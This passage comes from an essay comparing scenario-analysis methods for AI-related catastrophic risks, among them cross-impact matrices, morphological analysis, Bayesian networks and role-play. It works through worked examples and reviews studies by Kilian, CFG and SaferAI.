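The five events make 32 scenarios, which analysts narrow down by checking pairs of events rather than whole scenarios. There are ten pairs, each with four combinations of outcomes, so analysts make 40 checks of whether a combination could occur, most of which take a few seconds. They then discard every scenario that contains an impossible combination and keep the rest.

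In this study, no scenarios would be struck out, because the criteria for R and S allow both to happen and no other pair of events is contradictory. Analysts who strike out scenarios that merely seem unlikely are making probability judgements without writing them down. For example, they might remove a scenario with A and R but not S because governments would surely react, which is roughly why cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) rejected a similar scenario. *Polyscene* (2026) explains that in both methods, a consistency score determines which combinations qualify as scenarios.

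Morphological analysis can't measure compounding. If a scenario with A, R and H passes the consistency check, the three events can occur together, but A and R might still add nothing to the risk of H. As with probabilities, checking only pairs also misses some contradictions. For example, any two of three companies can each have 40% of a market, but all three can't.

Kilian and colleagues applied the method to 14 dimensions of AI development, such as the speed of progress and the strength of international governance. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. (The paper mentions 47 conditions, but its results cover 46, which matches this total.) People from universities, AI companies, government and online forums rated each condition. The impact survey was completed by 42 people and the likelihood survey by 79.

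| Condition | Average likelihood rating | Average impact rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, a sudden jump in AI capability | 45 | 88 |
| Arms race | 67 | 86 |
| AI that seeks influence | 65 | 84 |
| Advanced general AI in under 20 years | 42 | 78 |
| Advanced general AI in 20–40 years | 66 | 59 |
| Advanced general AI in over 40 years | 43 | 34 |
| Slow takeoff | 33 | 20 |

The likelihood ratings are not probabilities. The three periods for advanced AI exclude one another, yet their ratings add up to 151.

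Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each condition independently, then gave each pair of conditions the average of its two ratings, so a fast takeoff with an arms race has an impact of 87. No pair can therefore score higher than the worse of its two conditions, even if two harmless conditions would be disastrous together. They also report correlations between dimensions, some above 0.99. These show that the ratings rose and fell together, but Kilian and colleagues did not ask respondents whether one development would make another more likely. The list of 14 dimensions is still a useful source of events for a cross-impact study.

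In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five AI scenarios for policymakers. It began with 25 factors and kept nine, partly because they seemed causally independent of one another. Choosing independent factors avoids double counting, but it discards some of the links that a study of compounding needs. For instance, CFG dropped security at AI companies because its main effect is on other factors, such as whether powerful models leak.

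Nine yes-or-no factors make 512 combinations. CFG describes four exclusion rules that, if applied strictly, would leave 210. The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines. After several rounds of comments from 20 experts, it published five, some with more than one ending: a plateau, dominance by large companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a rapid takeoff.

One of the rules, which covers three factors at once, excludes worlds where one developer is at least a year ahead of all competitors, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and there is no international agreement. CFG considered this combination impossible. But read literally, it describes a world where a Chinese developer leads by a year, so the rule removes a future that many policymakers would want to consider. Publishing the rules makes such errors easy to find.

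CFG also excluded the combination of powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, not because it seemed unlikely but because scenarios with misuse seemed more relevant to policy. That is a reasonable way to choose scenarios for a workshop, but it means the pairing of open models with misuse is not a finding. CFG chose not to assign probabilities to any of its scenarios.

### Bayesian networks

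A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows, with a conditional probability table for each event. An event's parents are the events whose arrows point to it, and its table gives its probability for each combination of parents occurring or not occurring. If A and R are the parents of H, the table for H has four entries, shown in the last column below.

| Does A happen? | Does R happen? | Chance of this combination | Chance of H |
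|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 48% | 0.3% |
| Yes | No | 12% | 0.4% |
| No | Yes | 22% | 0.3% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 0.9% |

The entries are invented, but they fit the forecasters' estimates of 0.7% with A and 0.3% without it. A alone adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, R alone adds nothing, and the two together add 0.6 points. The network can therefore represent the three-way interaction that an ordinary matrix leaves out.

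Software can use the network to answer many other questions. For example, the overall risk of an epidemic is 0.42%, and A and R both happen in 18% of all futures but in 39% of those with an epidemic. If the arrows represent causes, preventing R would lower the risk to 0.33%, and so would banning R only after A had happened.

A network for all five events needs more answers. Suppose R depends on A, S depends on A and R, M depends on A and S, and H depends on all four. The tables then have 1, 2, 4, 4 and 16 entries, or 27 in total. The matrix needs 25 answers (five marginal probabilities and 20 cells), or 15 with multipliers. These counts understate the extra work the network takes, because some of its questions are much harder, such as the chance of an epidemic if A and M happen and R and S do not.

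Analysts also make a judgement when they leave out an arrow. On the fictional island in Roponen and Salo's paper, the amount of nuclear power gives no further information about energy storage once analysts know how much renewable energy there is, so those two factors need no arrow between them. Leaving out an arrow that matters produces a wrong answer without any warning. One way to catch the mistake is to show experts some of the probabilities the network implies and ask whether they look right.

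Ordinary networks can't contain feedback loops. The program calculates a scenario's probability by working through the events in order, and it can use an event's table only after it has the outcomes of that event's parents. If R and S were each other's parents, the program couldn't process either one first.

Modelling each year separately avoids the loop, as it does in a matrix. Each year gets its own copy of the events, and arrows run only from one year to the next, so each added year requires more tables.

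### Risk models for AI-enabled cyberattacks

The most detailed recent example of such networks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates the expected annual loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

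Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raised any one of these four factors by half, the loss would rise by $5 million, so the four separate increases total $20 million. If AI raised all four together, the loss would rise by about $41 million. The increases compound because the factors are multiplied, as in Righetti's model of bioterrorism.

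The models calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each step. An attack has up to 14 kinds of step, such as getting into a network and stealing data, and must succeed at every step the model includes. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming the previous one succeeded. The models then relate most of these estimates to AI's performance on one of two cybersecurity tests, Cybench or BountyBench, so analysts can see how the expected loss would change as AI improves.

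Collecting the estimates took a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. That model has ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a range and a confidence level, and then repeat them all after a discussion. For the other eight models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers.

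In seven of the nine models, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss compared with having no AI. Amateur phishing had the largest increase. AI that could solve every task in the two tests would raise the losses further. No single factor explained most of the increase across all the models.

In the other two models, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the loss. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause in the language model's ranges, which were narrower than the original data supported. Their formula for the average of a quantity is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6. If the best guess stays at 5 but the range narrows from 1–100 to 2–10, the average falls from about 20 to about 5. The fall in expected losses may therefore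 partly reflect overconfident estimates.

In the ransomware model for small companies, probability estimates from human experts and from experts simulated by a language model differed by less than 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The language model also sometimes estimated a smaller effect for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions stated that this AI could solve all the easier tasks too. Human experts also made mistakes. One estimated a factor at a third of its level without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that level.

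Errors like these are easier to find than most errors in a cross-impact matrix, because each number describes a specific step and should rise with AI capability. But finding them doesn't make the total reliable. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They left out improvements in defence and assumed that attackers could get round any safeguards on the AI, which is like leaving S out of the five-event study.

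The models also include fewer interactions than a Bayesian network allows. Each factor depends on only one test, so the experts didn't estimate what an AI that was good at both tests could do. Asking about every combination of five levels on two tests would raise the number of estimates per expert from 50 to 250.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by the same team, sets out the general approach. The approach is meant to cover biological weapons too, but the paper doesn't claim that it suits diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as disruption of the job market. A route from AI advice through a robotic laboratory to an epidemic has clear enough steps for this kind of model, but the gradual effect of AI on manufacturing probably doesn't.

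### Asking forecasters directly

If analysts already suspect a particular combination, they can ask about it without building a matrix. For A, R and H, they need seven estimates: the chance of A, the chance of R with and without A, and the chance of H in each of the four cases. These are the numbers in the conditional probability table above, so this method represents compounding as well as a small network does. At two minutes each, the questions take about 15 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk surveys and Righetti's estimates already cover questions of this general form, though for AI alone.

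An eighth question, about the overall risk of H, provides a check. The answers in the table imply a risk of 0.42%, so an expert who gives those answers but separately estimates 0.2% has contradicted at least one of them and can look for the mistake.

Direct questions are a poor way to discover dangers. If the real problem were that desktop machines let users avoid legal checks, seven answers about A and R would not reveal it. Forecasters answering these questions also have to make their own assumptions about M and S.

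### Stories and role-play

In the most common form of narrative scenario planning, a group identifies the forces that matter, picks the two most uncertain and writes a story for each combination of their extremes. *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* (Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde) illustrates this with a mining company that supplies metals for electric car batteries. The two forces are car sales (20 or 100 million) and the interest rate (−2% or 15%), so the company writes four stories.

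A study of compounding should use the two suspected causes, A and R, as the axes, rather than the two most uncertain factors, which are the usual choice. The four stories then describe neither event, A alone, R alone, and both, which are the cases that the compounding inequality compares. Forecasters could then estimate the probability of H in each story. The other events become details, so each story represents only one of the eight ways M, S and H could turn out.

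Stories can include details that a matrix leaves out, such as how long a parliament takes to pass a law, who opposes it and what a laboratory does in the meantime. CFG wrote its scenarios year by year for this reason. These details can also mislead, since a vivid account of an attack may seem more likely than a dull one even though every added detail makes it less likely. Readers have to notice for themselves when an event comes too early or a government acts out of character, because no calculation flags errors in a story.

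In role-play, players make decisions in place of the author. They might represent a government, an AI company and a firm that rents out robotic laboratories, and the organisers could announce in the second round that A has happened. The players' reactions may reveal a delay or a loophole that nobody had thought to ask about. But each game follows a single path. If a dangerous reaction occurs in one game out of ten, the organisers need to run 22 games for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. The reaction's frequency across games also isn't a forecast, because players who risk nothing may be bolder than real officials.

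Software may eventually cover many scenarios and show the order of events in each. *Polyscene* describes a system that generates narratives from actions, constraints and drivers. Analysts supply these inputs, so they can inspect and change the model behind the narratives, but they still have to list the right actions.

### Derbyshire's objections to probability

Some scenario planners would reject most of the methods above because they use probabilities. In the 1970s and 1980s, the oil company Shell avoided probabilities in its scenarios because they require a complete list of outcomes, and planners cannot list outcomes that nobody has imagined. In *The siren call of probability*, Derbyshire (2017) extends the objection to experts' subjective probabilities, arguing that these share many of the problems of probabilities based on past frequencies.

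Roponen and Salo list seven of Derbyshire's concerns and offer replies to three of them: determinism, openness and additivity.

- **Determinism** is the worry that each outcome belongs to only one scenario. They reply that in their method an outcome can belong to many scenarios with different probabilities.
- **Openness** is the worry about unimagined outcomes. They reply that giving each outcome a probability helps experts check whether the list is complete, and that analysts can add factors later.
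- **Additivity** is the requirement that probabilities add up to 100%. They reply that analysts can split an outcome into more detailed ones without discarding earlier judgements.

The reply about determinism is convincing, and the one about additivity works when analysts split an outcome already in the study. If R has a 40% chance, they can divide that 40% between laboratories in Europe and laboratories elsewhere. The reply about openness is weaker. R either happens or doesn't, so its two outcomes cover every possibility, but that doesn't help analysts notice an event missing from the study.

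The other four concerns are that the world changes, that some decisions are unique and alter everything after them, that experts' opinions are hard to combine, and that the judgements are subjective. Roponen and Salo concede that better calculation can't resolve these, and suggest careful questioning of experts instead. The concern about change seems the most serious for AI. Careful questioning would help experts state their beliefs, but it wouldn't make 20th-century epidemic records more relevant to a world with robotic laboratories.

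In *Borrowing from Keynes*, Derbyshire and colleagues also argue that a probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In an example they take from Gärdenfors and Sahlin, someone who knows two tennis players well and expects a close match gives each a 50% chance. Someone who has never heard of either player may also say 50%, but would be less willing to bet. Derbyshire and colleagues propose ranking factors by the weight of evidence, a concept from the economist John Maynard Keynes. A cross-impact study can keep its probabilities and do something similar by labelling each cell as measured, elicited or guessed.

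Another alternative is to ask how plausible an outcome is instead of how probable. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed judging how surprising an outcome would be. Several rival outcomes can all be unsurprising, so adding a new one doesn't require rating the others as less plausible. However, an experiment by Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues found that participants interpreted "probable" and "plausible" similarly. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), Derbyshire says this is to be expected, because people also judge plausibility from past events and known possibilities. Replacing "probable" with "plausible" in a questionnaire may therefore make little difference.

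People who decide how much to spend on prevention have to estimate how much it lowers the risk. Suppose a law would cost $1 billion and an epidemic would cost $500 billion. The law pays for itself if it lowers the chance of an epidemic by more than 0.2 percentage points. A government that passes or rejects the law on these grounds is judging whether the reduction is larger than that, even if it never states a number.

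The best objection to cross-impact analysis remains that it begins with a fixed list, which can leave out developments nobody anticipated. The same objection applies to every method that begins this way, including morphological analysis. Stories and role-play handle the problem somewhat better because people can introduce something new halfway through.

### Comparisons between methods

Hardly anyone has tested these methods against one another. FoAM's *scenario methods*, an online collection of notes, quotes an exploratory comparison of four ways to build scenarios: the two-axis grid, causal layered analysis (which examines the beliefs behind a problem), the Manoa approach (which combines several emerging changes) and a set of standard story patterns. The comparison didn't include cross-impact analysis. It found that different methods led to different narratives and insights, but that doesn't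 show which method is better.

Researchers could compare the methods by giving the five events to three panels of similar experts. One panel would fill in a matrix, another would build a network, and the third would name the combinations that worried it most. Independent judges could compare the dangers each panel found per hour of work. If the third panel did as well as the first, most studies could skip the matrix.

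Until somebody runs that test, the choice has to rest on what each method can represent and what it costs.

| Method | What the five-event study needs | What it produces | How it represents compounding | How an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-impact matrix | 25 probabilities, or 15 answers with multipliers | Event and scenario probabilities | By an assumed rule, unless experts answer extra questions | Contradictory cells |
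| Morphological analysis | 40 checks of whether two outcomes can coexist | A list of possible scenarios | Shows that events can coincide, but not the added risk | Someone disputes a rule, or an excluded scenario happens |
| Bayesian network | About 27 probabilities, depending on the arrows | Scenario probabilities and effects of policies | Directly, in the table for H | Experts reject a probability that the network implies |
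| Direct questions | Seven answers about A, R and H | The risk in four cases | Directly, for the chosen pair only | The answers don't match the overall risk |
| Two-axis stories | Two axes and four stories | Detailed sequences of events | In words, if the two causes are the axes | A reader spots an implausible step |
| Role-play | Players, roles and several hours per game | One path per game | Through players' reactions, without a size | Different groups react very differently |

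### When to use a matrix

A matrix is the right first step when a study has around ten events from several fields and nobody knows which links matter. A virologist and a robotics engineer may each know half of a dangerous chain of events, and filling in the matrix gives them a reason to discuss the half they don't know. Ten events require 45 multipliers, which take about an hour and a half to answer, plus time to discuss the contradictions. If experts can judge only the direction and strength of the links, CIB is a better choice. Workshops can also use morphological analysis to gather the inputs, as *Towards participatory cross-impact balance analysis* proposes for studies of the energy transition.

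Once the matrix has identified a few important causes of the catastrophe, it should feed into a second model if a decision depends on how much those causes jointly raise the risk. Experts can then fill in a conditional probability table for the catastrophe and keep the matrix for the links among its causes. Roponen and Salo turned their 3D-printing matrix into a network that ran from global developments through conditions in Finland to the military's own choices. That order suits most policy studies because it makes the effect of a decision easy to trace. If delays or feedback matter most, the second model has to represent each year separately.

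Analysts should skip the matrix in three situations. If they already know which combination worries them, or must decide within days, asking direct questions is faster. If the steps to harm are well understood, as in many cyberattacks, they can model those steps. If nobody can yet describe the events clearly enough to say whether they have happened, analysts should start with stories or role-play.

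The five-event study is past the stage where a full matrix is most useful, because its list is short and four possible causes of H are known. A good plan would be to collect four marginal probabilities and six multipliers for A, R, M and S, then the 16 entries in the table for H. This would require 26 answers, one more than the full matrix of conditional probabilities. The answers would show directly whether any of the four possible causes make one another more dangerous.
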